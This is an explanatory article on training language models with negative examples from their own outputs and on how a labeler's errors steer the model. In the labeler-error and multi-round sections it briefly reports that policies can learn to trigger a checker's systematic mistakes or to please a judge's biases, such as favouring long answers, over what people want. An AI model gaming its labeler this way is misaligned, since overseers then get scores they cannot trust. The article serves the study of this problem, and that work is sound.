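# Training a model on its own failures, and the drift toward the labeler's blind spots

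## What does it mean to train a model on its own failures?

A language model is a program that continues text, and it gets most of its ability from imitating text that people wrote. Developers then collect examples of what the model should not write, such as insults or statements that contradict each other, and train it further to make those outputs less likely. People can write or gather these examples once, and developers can reuse them indefinitely. Alternatively, the model generates outputs, an automatic detector marks some of them as failures, the model trains on the result, and the cycle repeats. Failures produced this way are easy to collect, and they are mistakes the model really makes. But what counts as a mistake now depends on the detector, which is sometimes wrong.

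### Why good examples are not enough

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole output $y$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The program writes a reply by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it, and repeating. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by reward).

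Ordinary training makes the tokens of the training text more probable. Probabilities sum to one, so everything else becomes less probable on the whole, but the procedure doesn't single out the outputs that should lose the most probability. A wrong answer that closely resembles a right one may lose very little.

Clean data would not fix this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model that fits its training text well will generate errors even if the text contains none. They turn the model into a classifier that counts a string as valid if the model gives it enough probability. Up to some correction terms, the model generates errors at a rate at least twice the classifier's error rate. Birthdays are a clear example, because no pattern connects a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect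 a freshly trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Repetition also shows how a model's output can differ from its training examples. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) had a model continue passages by always choosing the most probable next token. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. This problem has mostly disappeared from chatbots, but Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found it again in models that write out long chains of reasoning. One small model got stuck in loops in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems, compared with 4% for the larger model whose answers it had learned to imitate.

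Training on only good examples can reduce toxic language without eliminating it. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave language models harmless sentence openings and drew 25 continuations of each. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the openings. Further training on only non-toxic documents reduced this to 23%. Removing toxic text before training also has a drawback. When Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added posts from the forum 4chan to the training text of small models, the models became more toxic, but they also became better at recognizing toxicity and easier to steer away from it. This is an argument for leaving some toxic text in the training data and correcting the behavior afterwards.

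Language models have also continued to contradict themselves. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that told its user it was a stay-at-home mom and then, a moment later, that it had no kids yet. Making chatbots bigger had not fixed this. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) still found inconsistent answers from DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, strong reasoning models of that year, on tasks as simple as comparing points on a line.

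A *negative* is an output that training uses as an example of what the policy should not produce. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, isolated what negatives add. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school science questions with correct answers. Its accuracy on new questions rose from 60% to 66%, but plausible wrong answers stayed nearly as likely as before. They then trained a second copy on the same questions with wrong answers, and picked whichever option the first copy favored most strongly relative to the second. Accuracy rose to 81%. Plausible wrong answers helped most, though even answers from an unrelated test helped. The gain may not be as large for a chatbot, because the test was multiple choice and the pair of models cannot easily write text. It makes sense that negatives help, though, because they identify which of the many wrong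 outputs training should make less likely.

### The loop

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, set out the cycle that most of the later work varies. (CRINGE is short for "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration".) They start with a dataset $D_0$ of good and bad replies and a classifier $c$ trained on that same data. Then they

1. train the policy on the current dataset until it converges;
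2. have it write new replies to the prompts of the original dataset;
3. let the classifier label each reply good or bad, and add the replies with their labels to the dataset;
4. return to step 1 with the larger dataset.

In symbols, if $\pi_n$ is the policy after the $n$th training, the dataset grows by

$$D_n = D_{n-1} \cup \{(x, y, c(x,y)) : x \in D_0,\ y \sim \pi_n(\cdot \mid x)\}$$

A *round* is one pass through generating, labeling and training. Adolphs and colleagues trained the policy twice, which raised the share of safe replies from 94.5% to 99.9%, as judged by the same classifier that had labeled the data. A person could do the labeling instead, and other systems use a program or a reward model (a model that scores outputs, usually trained on human preferences). The *labeler* is whatever decides that an output is a failure.

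Step 3 adds the approved replies as well as the rejected ones. If the labeler approves a reply, the next round trains the policy to imitate it.

The alternative is to keep $D_0$ and add nothing to it. A *static negative* comes from a set that was collected once and is reused unchanged in every round. Nie and colleagues built such a set, and Adolphs and colleagues used it as starting data. Crowdworkers continued snippets of dialogue so that the last line contradicted something earlier. This gave 17,713 contradictory dialogues, and three other people confirmed the contradiction in 4,121 of them. Labels of that kind are hard to improve on. But the workers were contradicting themselves on purpose, and a chatbot may do it differently, so Nie and colleagues also collected 764 conversations with bots to test their detectors on. A static set also doesn't change as the policy does, so after a few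 rounds the policy may no longer produce anything that resembles it.

*Self-generated negatives* come from the current policy or a very recent version of it, so they change as the policy changes. Researchers also call them on-policy, and call static negatives off-policy.

Suppose a user complains to a chatbot that a deaf neighbor's alarm clock rings for an hour every morning. In round one, the policy writes, "Somebody should throw the damn clock at his thick head." The labeler is a toxicity classifier that flags any reply it scores above 0.5. It scores this one 0.94, so the reply goes into the dataset as a negative example. Training then makes that sentence and similar ones less probable, which makes other replies more probable. Which replies gain probability depends on the loss function, the formula that training minimizes.

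In round two, the model answers the same complaint with "People like that shouldn't be allowed to live alone." The reply contains no rude words, so the labeler scores it 0.2 and it enters the dataset as a reply to imitate. Another sample from the same round reads, "I'm deaf too, and I use a lamp that flashes instead of ringing." The word "deaf" appeared mostly in insults in the labeler's training data, so this helpful reply scores 0.6 and becomes a negative example.

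### How a labeler goes wrong

The cruel reply that got through is a *missed failure*. The helpful reply that the labeler flagged is a *false alarm*.

| | Labeler flags the output | Labeler passes the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is a real failure** | Correct | Missed failure |
| **The output is acceptable** | False alarm | Correct |

The term "false positive" is confusing here because it can refer to opposite mistakes. Papers on verifiers, which are labelers that check whether an answer is correct, use it for a missed failure, because a verifier's positive verdict is acceptance. People who build toxicity detectors tend to use it for a false alarm, because a detector's positive verdict is "toxic".

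Labelers differ in the kinds of error they tend to make. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports figures for two verifiers on one mathematics benchmark. A checker built from fixed rules produced 10.4% false alarms, mostly on correct answers in an unexpected format, and no missed failures. A language model doing the same job produced 16.2% false alarms and 33.6% missed failures.

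Rates like these leave out something that matters more over many rounds, which is whether the errors follow a pattern. An error is random if, once we know whether the output is really acceptable, nothing else about the prompt or the output affects the chance of a wrong label. Say the labeler misses a share $m$ of real failures and raises false alarms on a share $a$ of acceptable outputs. Acceptable outputs then pass with probability $1-a$ and failures with probability $m$, so the difference that training has to work with is

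$$(1-a) - m = 1 - a - m$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $m = 0.1$, good outputs pass 80% of the time and bad ones 10%. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect labeler, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, but more weakly.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish a labeler's random errors from its systematic ones, which depend on what the prompt and output contain. To study the difference, they built arithmetic checkers with deliberate defects. One rejected correct answers if they were in English, and another accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. Random error rates stay constant during training, but systematic ones can change because the policy can learn to trigger the error or avoid it. When that happens, an error rate measured before training no longer applies. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy can exploit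 a wrong acceptance only if it produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so it may never find even a glaring defect in the labeler.

Real detectors have similar defects. Gehman and colleagues describe earlier findings that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man", and of text in African American English, partly because they rely on individual words. A *blind spot* is a kind of output that the labeler systematically misjudges. If the labeler in the invented case flags most replies that mention deafness, then "do not mention deafness" becomes part of the *effective specification*, the rule that training actually enforces, whatever its designers intended.

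Much also depends on whether the labeler changes during training. Adolphs and colleagues used a *frozen* labeler, which they trained before the loop began and did not update. Training moves the policy away from the outputs on which a frozen labeler was trained, so the labeler ends up judging text unlike its training data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) instead update the labeler, a reward model. In every round, they collect new preferences on the latest policy's outputs and retrain the reward model before training the policy again. These preferences have to come from a better source than the old labeler, or retraining would reproduce the old labeler's blind spots. In their experiments, a much larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of human judges.

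### From repetition penalties to verifiers

The idea goes back at least to 2019, when Welleck and colleagues penalized repetition in their model's own continuations. Their labeler was a rule that looked for repeated word sequences, so it rarely erred about what it measured. In 2022, CRINGE replaced the rule with a learned classifier, which extended the method to failures that no simple rule can catch. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) moved from good and bad labels to preferences. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training uses the best and the worst as a pair, mixed with the original human preferences. Training makes the worst of the four less likely even if it is a decent response. Most open reasoning models now come from reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers, usually with a method called group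 relative policy optimization. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and training compares each score with the group's average. If a verifier accepts two responses out of eight, training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats the rejected responses as on-policy negatives. Each round of writing, scoring and training is now a single training step, and a run contains hundreds of them.

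With a static training set, anyone can read the file to see what the policy is learning from. In the loop, the file keeps changing. Early on, the policy fails often and in obvious ways, and most of what the labeler flags is probably bad. Several rounds later, obvious failures are rare. The flagged outputs may then be the hard cases that remain, or they may be acceptable outputs flagged by mistake, such as people explaining how a flashing lamp wakes them up. Because the labeler's own judgment is in doubt, telling these apart requires an *independent check*, a measure of quality that played no part in labeling the training data.

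## How does a training loss use a negative, and does it matter who wrote it?

A labeler marks a whole reply as a failure, but a language model writes the reply one token at a time. The loss function determines how training converts that one mark into changes in many token probabilities. Losses differ in how strongly they lower the negative's probability and in which outputs gain the probability it loses. The result also depends on how likely the policy was to write the negative, so it matters where the negative came from.

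The model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $s_i$, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Raising one logit makes that token more probable and every other token less probable. Training adjusts the network's weights, but the arithmetic is easier if we pretend it moves the logits directly, each in proportion to its effect on the loss. Below, $\eta$ is the size of one training step.

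### Unlikelihood and CRINGE

Call the negative token $n$. The unlikelihood loss, which Welleck and colleagues introduced to reduce repetition, is

$$-\log(1 - p_n)$$

It is close to zero when the negative is improbable and grows without limit as $p_n$ approaches 1. One step lowers the negative's logit by $\eta\,p_n$ and raises every other logit by

$$\eta\,\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\,p_i$$

The tokens that were already probable therefore get the biggest boost. Nothing in the formula depends on whether those tokens are any good.

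CRINGE picks a specific replacement. The data contain a bad token but no correction, so Adolphs and colleagues use the model's own ranking as a guess at one. They take the $k$ highest-scoring tokens other than the negative, draw one at random according to their probabilities, and compare its logit $s_+$ with the negative's:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s_n - s_+}\right)$$

The negative's logit falls by $\eta\,\sigma(s_n - s_+)$, the drawn token's logit rises by the same amount, and the other logits don't change. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In both methods, developers add the negative loss, with an adjustable weight, to the ordinary loss on good examples.

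Take the reply about the deaf neighbor again: "Somebody should throw the damn clock at his thick head." Suppose only five tokens can follow "Somebody should", and "throw" is the negative. The logits are invented, and the step size is 1.

| Next token | Logit | Before | After unlikelihood | After CRINGE, "talk" drawn | After CRINGE, "help" drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk | 2.0 | 47.0% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 46.2% |
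| **throw** | 1.5 | 28.5% | 20.6% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| help | 1.0 | 17.3% | 17.8% | 15.4% | 31.7% |
| call | 0.0 | 6.4% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 6.3% |
| clock | −2.0 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Unlikelihood takes about 8 points from "throw", and nearly all of them go to "talk", the most likely token. With CRINGE, the token that gains is drawn at random from the top $k$. If $k$ is 3, the draw picks "talk" about two times in three and "help" about one time in four. Over many steps, CRINGE also favors tokens that are already likely under the policy, but it spreads the gains more widely than unlikelihood does and never promotes a token from outside the top $k$.

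Xu and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer CRINGE, since unlikelihood might accidentally promote rare or low-quality tokens. In the example the rare tokens lose a little probability, but when the negative holds more than half of the probability, every other token gains.

Both losses rely on a better alternative being among the policy's most likely outputs. If the runner-up to "throw" were "smack", the probability would go to "smack", and finding that error would take another round of labeling.

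### DPO and group-relative training

A blunter approach is to minimize $\log p_n$. One gradient step then lowers the negative's logit by $\eta(1-p_n)$ and raises every other logit by $\eta\,p_i$. The unlikelihood update equals this one multiplied by $p_n/(1-p_n)$. When the negative is already very improbable, that factor is tiny, so unlikelihood barely changes the policy. The log-probability loss lacks this factor and lowers the logits of those negatives the most. The two dominant methods today both work with log-probabilities.

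Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs, in which a labeler preferred one response $y^+$ to another, $y^-$. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the policy to that copy. The expression in brackets is the *margin*, which measures how far training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The gradient is

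$$-\beta\,(1-a)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y^- \mid x)\big], \qquad a = \sigma(\text{margin})$$

At the start, the policy and its copy are identical, so the margin is zero and $a$ is one half for every pair. As the margin grows, $a$ approaches 1 and the pair gradually stops affecting training. A pair's weight in training depends only on how far training has already separated the two responses, so a rejected response the policy would write once in a million tries starts with the same weight as one it writes all the time. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less probable.

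Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no fixed pairs. It compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group, and multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the resulting *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

GRPO treats a response with a negative advantage as a negative, and it limits how far a single update can move the policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a share $p$ of the group is correct. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that each correct answer then has weight $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong answer has weight $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. With two correct answers out of eight, the weights are 1.73 and −0.58. With seven correct, they are 0.38 and −2.65, so the one failure counts as much as the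 seven successes together.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. For these, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives weights of $1-p$ for a success and $-p$ for a failure, so each failure still counts for more as the policy improves. It therefore becomes more important that the remaining failures are real.

GRPO gives every token in a failed response the same advantage, including tokens that didn't contribute to the failure. The factor $1-p_n$ partly protects those tokens. If the policy gives the next token a probability of 99%, perhaps because grammar requires it, the token's logit falls by only a hundredth of what it would without the factor. Zhu and colleagues credit this with preserving the basic knowledge that a model brings to training. Unlikelihood instead pushes hardest on the tokens the model considers most probable. This mattered less in its original use, where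 it penalized only repeated tokens.

### Negatives the policy would almost never write

Suppose a crowdworker contributes a static negative, "Somebody should clock him." The policy in the example gives "clock" less than a 1% chance at that position. Here is one step of the log-probability loss on "throw", compared with one step on "clock":

| Next token | Before | Negative is "throw" | Negative is "clock" |
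|---|---|---|---|
| talk | 47.0% | 64.1% | 53.4% |
| throw | 28.5% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| help | 17.3% | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| call | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| clock | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

When "throw" is the negative, it loses 16.6 points, and "talk" gains about as much. "Clock" already has a very low probability, so it loses only 0.6 points as the negative, yet "talk" gains 6.4. The rest of that gain comes from tokens that nobody flagged, including "help", which is a decent choice. This happens because the update raises every other logit in proportion to its token's probability, so the logit of the most likely token, "talk", rises the most. After enough of these steps, the policy outputs "talk" almost every time.

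Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this the *squeezing effect*. They proved for a simple classifier that the most probable alternative always gains, and that the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and the negative is improbable. To look for it in language models, they trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 fixed preference pairs. Every type of response they tracked lost probability, including the preferred ones. The string made up of the model's most probable token at each position gained, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. They suspect that this is why models start repeating phrases when DPO runs too long.

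Their remedy also tests the explanation. Before DPO, they trained the model to imitate the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones, so that the negatives would no longer be improbable. At first this made the model slightly worse, and it won only 47% of comparisons against the ordinary one, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The test isn't perfectly clean, because most of the rejected responses in these datasets were reasonable, so the extra training may have helped in other ways. But it did slow the squeezing, as the explanation predicts.

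DPO's shrinking weight only partly limits the damage. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, attributes this to "easy negatives", which the model already separates well from the preferred response. Their weight is small, but often not small enough to prevent the damage. Plain reinforcement learning on another policy's outputs has no such weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the negative half of that objective rewards the policy for moving as far as possible from the data, which eventually drives logits toward minus infinity. Stopping early or penalizing drift helps, but only because it partly ignores the negatives.

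Training on self-generated negatives is self-limiting, because an output stops appearing in the data once the policy stops writing it. A static negative is reused on every pass, however improbable it has become.

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker argument for self-generated data. It claims that DPO learns nothing from a preferred response that the reference model would almost never write, because the response's ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ becomes enormous and the pair's weight vanishes. But the ratio starts at 1 for every response, however rare. It becomes enormous only if training has already made the response much more probable, which is what the pair was meant to do.

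Static negatives can also teach a model text it didn't know. In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) used DPO to train a small model to avoid thousands of random passwords whenever the prompt began with "regular". He then trained it to produce 95% of them after the word "reverse". The model had seen the other 5% only as negatives, but after "reverse" it gave them 13% more probability than random guessing would, on average over eight runs.

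This is a small effect in a contrived setup, and it appeared only with the two prefixes and with half of the network frozen. But it shows that a model can memorize a string to avoid it and then reproduce it in another context. A self-generated negative carries less of this risk because the policy could already generate it.

### Negatives the policy does write

If the policy produces an insult in 30% of its replies to some prompt, about 30% of the samples will contain it, and a competent labeler will flag most of them. An insult it produces once in a million replies will hardly ever be sampled. Sampling therefore concentrates the negatives on the policy's frequent failures, and making those less likely frees a lot of probability for other replies.

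Zhu and colleagues tested how far this can go by leaving out the good examples. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program checked them. One version learned only from the correct answers, one only from the wrong ones, and one from both, using GRPO. They measured how often each version solved a test problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded.

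| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Zhu and colleagues thus got almost the full benefit of GRPO on MATH without ever rewarding a correct answer. Training on correct answers alone improved the first attempt but made the model less varied, so that it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than before training. Training on wrong answers alone preserved the variety. (AIME is a much harder competition with only 30 problems, so the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to two problems.)

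This is compatible with the squeezing effect, which makes a policy less varied, because the effect of a negative depends on how probable the wrong step was. Pushing down a wrong step that was the policy's most likely choice spreads probability among the alternatives, but pushing down an improbable step moves probability to the most likely one.

Training on negatives alone has limits, because the freed probability goes to answers that were already likely under the policy. The right answer has to be among them. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining the model's existing knowledge, and their models were already strong in mathematics. Their answer-checking program was also far more reliable than a toxicity classifier.

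The one-step formulas don't determine where the probability goes over a whole training run, when negatives and good examples act together. Wang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025, revised 2026). They took the answers that the fully trained model wrote and checked whether the negative half of each update, at earlier stages of training, was making those answers more or less probable.

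Training on negatives alone pushed toward the final answers throughout. Under DPO, the negative half did so only late in training, and only on prompts from a different dataset. Under GRPO, it consistently pushed away from the final answers while the positive half pushed toward them. Wang and colleagues think that the negatives in GRPO keep alternatives available long enough for the policy to try them, though their measurements can't show that the alternatives were better. The squeezing account is therefore too simple for GRPO. All of these methods, though, put downward pressure on the probability of the flagged output itself.

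A policy can shift in unintended ways even when it writes its own negatives. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the preferred response loses probability during training even though the loss is falling. They trained small models to prefer the answer "No" over "Never". In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the responses that gained the most probability.

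The pretense that training moves logits directly breaks down here. A model stores a vector $W_z$ for every token $z$, and computes the token's logit by multiplying that vector with another one that represents the text so far. Training on the pair shifts the text's vector, and the logit of any third token changes roughly in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\ W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

"No" and "Never" have similar meanings and vectors, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share. The remainder can happen to point toward "Yes".

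Razin and colleagues then tested a setup closer to real safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests. A judge model identified the refusals, and refusals were marked as preferred over compliant responses. The model already refused most of the time, so for more than 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals (or, for a few, both complied), and in those cases a reward model picked the winner. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the model refuse more, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. There was no such drop when the model was trained on a fixed set of pairs that other models had written and people had labeled, or on only the 5% of self-generated pairs whose two responses differed most.

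On this evidence, a policy's own outputs can make worse training data than someone else's. The problem was that the two responses in each pair were similar, as two samples from a well-trained policy often are. In most of these pairs the negative was also an acceptable refusal, so treating it as a failure was very close to a false alarm. Training lowered its probability anyway because each pair has to have a negative.

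### When the label is wrong

None of the formulas contains a term for whether the label is correct. The negative's probability and the size of its weight determine the update, and both can be high for an output wrongly labeled a failure.

Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to one problem at a time and measured how much more probable the correct answers became. For some problems the probability barely rose, and for others it fell. Removing the negatives usually fixed this. Among the negatives for the worst-affected problems, the researchers found answers that were almost right, and one that was entirely right but in the wrong format. Their theory predicts that a negative does more damage to correct answers when the model's internal representation of it is closer to theirs. But training without any negatives lowered average performance by 1.3%, so discarding them all is a poor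 solution.

The same thing can happen within a single answer. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Late in training, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the same documents as the search in a correct answer. The label on each whole answer was right, but GRPO penalized the good search along with the bad conclusion. The correct answers became steadily less probable, the model eventually wrote nonsense in place of its first search, and training collapsed.

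In the "Somebody should" example, suppose the policy continues, "talk to him about alarms for deaf people," and the labeler flags the reply because of the word "deaf". One step of the log-probability loss lowers the probability of "talk" from 47.0% to 29.5%, a slightly bigger drop than for "throw" when it was the negative. "Throw" rises from 28.5% to 40.4%, so the most probable continuation is now the one that leads to the insult.

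## Do self-generated negatives beat a fixed set over successive rounds?

The choice between static and self-generated negatives should matter more over several rounds than in the single updates worked through so far, because only self-generated negatives change as the policy changes. Experiments mostly favor self-generated data for models that already write good answers, and static data for models that don't. But most of these experiments change the preferred responses along with the negatives, which makes the negatives' contribution harder to isolate.

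### Two rounds with one labeler

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds each and tried every combination of static and self-generated pairs. The static pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which various language models answer about 60,000 prompts. For the self-generated pairs, the current policy answered each of the same prompts twice. PairRM, a small preference model, chose the better answer in every pair, replacing GPT-4's original labels on the static pairs, so that only the source of the answers differed.

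The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with answers written by GPT-4. These are the win rates after a statistical correction for GPT-4's preference for long answers:

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Static | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Self-generated | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
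| Static | Static | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Static | Self-generated | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Self-generated | Static | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Self-generated | Self-generated | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Self-generated pairs improved Llama-3-8B, which had already been trained on human preferences, more than static pairs did from every starting point. Training used the same prompts and number of rounds for both kinds of data, so extra training can't explain the difference. A second round on the static pairs added only 0.1 points. Each round used a fresh reference copy of the policy, which reset the weights DPO gave the pairs, so lost weight can't explain the small gain.

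Zephyr had been trained on example conversations but not on preferences. Static pairs beat self-generated ones by 7 points in the first round, but self-generated pairs did better by 9.5 points in the second round when the first had used static pairs. Zephyr did much worse when trained on its own answers in both rounds.

Phi-2, the smallest of the three models, barely improved with any data. With 805 prompts, a win rate this low has a sampling error of roughly 0.8 points, so most of the differences in its column could be chance. But Sun and colleagues found that two other weak models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, also did better with static pairs from every starting point.

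The winning models also wrote longer answers. Two self-generated rounds made Llama-3's answers 29% longer, compared with 9% for a static round followed by a self-generated one. The model trained on two self-generated rounds leads the other by 8.7 points without the length correction and by 4.0 points with it. Zephyr's best version wrote answers three times as long as the original model's. The correction deals with length, but PairRM and GPT-4 may share other preferences, and a policy that learned to satisfy those would also score better here.

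No order of training is safe in general. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with another pairwise loss, SLiC-HF, a static round followed by a self-generated one lowered Llama-3 to 12.7%, about half its starting score. The same order had raised it to 40.6% with DPO.

### Why weak models need other models' answers

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern with two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely writes a good answer, so its own samples contain little worth reinforcing and it needs varied answers from elsewhere. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy already writes decent answers, and the quality of the pairs matters more than their variety.

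To test this, they trained Zephyr on pairs of answers written by Llama-3, again labeled by PairRM. The gains in win rate were:

| Source of the pairs | Starting from the original Zephyr | Starting after one static round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (static) | +12.7 points | +3.0 points |
| Llama-3 | +5.4 points | +8.6 points |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 points | +12.5 points |

Llama-3's answers are off-policy for Zephyr, but after the static round they still gave more than half of the advantage that self-generated pairs had over static ones. Much of the benefit of self-generated data in this experiment therefore didn't depend on Zephyr having written it.

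GPT-4 preferred Llama-3's answers to the better answers in UltraFeedback 59% of the time, which fits the idea that quality matters in the second stage. The evidence about variety is weaker because Sun and colleagues measure "diversity" by how differently a model rates the two answers in a pair, which reflects contrast within pairs more than variety across the dataset.

The paper also proposes a low-compute rule for choosing between the two data sources. PairRM compares the policy's own answers with the static ones on 2,000 prompts, and the policy trains on its own answers if they win more than half the time. At the start, Llama-3's answers won 62%, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The printed formula for this score gives the static answers' share instead, but the algorithm and the conclusions only make sense with the share used here. Across the three models and three starting points, the rule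 picked the better source in eight of nine cases.

The rule failed for Zephyr after a self-generated round. PairRM preferred Zephyr's answers to the static ones 58% of the time, but training on the static pairs worked better. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the low quality of Zephyr's answers, which won only 46% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4 compared Zephyr's answers with only the better static answer for each prompt. Still, we would expect this pattern if Zephyr had learned to satisfy PairRM in particular. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that with a biased labeler, their rule picks the best data for training a model to agree with the labeler, which may not be the best data for people.

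### Separating the negatives from the preferred answers

When Sun and colleagues switched from static to self-generated pairs, both the preferred and the rejected answers changed. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) changed one at a time. They had a large reward model rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with answers of different ranks as the preferred and rejected ones. Before this training, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.7%.

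| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Fourth | 34.5% |
| Best | Third | 34.2% |
| Best | Second | 33.6% |
| Second | Worst | 30.9% |
| Third | Worst | 26.7% |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8% |

The quality of the preferred answers mattered more than the quality of the negatives. Using the second-best answer instead of the worst as the negative lowered performance by 2.9 points, while using the fourth-best answer instead of the best as the preferred response lowered it by 10.7.

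Their theory explains why. Suppose that, for some prompt $x$, preferred answers come from a distribution $w$ and rejected ones from a distribution $l$, independently of each other. If a pair consists of answers $a$ and $b$, the odds that $a$ is the preferred one are

$$\frac{w(a)\,l(b)}{w(b)\,l(a)}$$

DPO fits its margin to the logarithm of these odds. The policy that minimizes the loss is therefore

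$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{w(y \mid x)}{l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If an answer almost never appears as preferred, its ratio is close to zero whether it appears among the negatives often or occasionally. It therefore makes little difference which bad answers the negatives contain.

Good answers among the negatives make a large difference. A typical $\beta$ is 0.1 or less, so the exponent $1/\beta$ is at least 10. Suppose a labeler's blind spot makes one kind of acceptable answer appear twice as often among the negatives as among the preferred answers. At the optimum, that answer has about a thousandth ($2^{-10}$) of the weight it would have had if it appeared equally often in both. Real training stops long before this optimum, but it moves toward it. Pan and colleagues varied how bad the negatives were but always rejected the answer that their reward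 model ranked lower, so their results don't show that false alarms are harmless.

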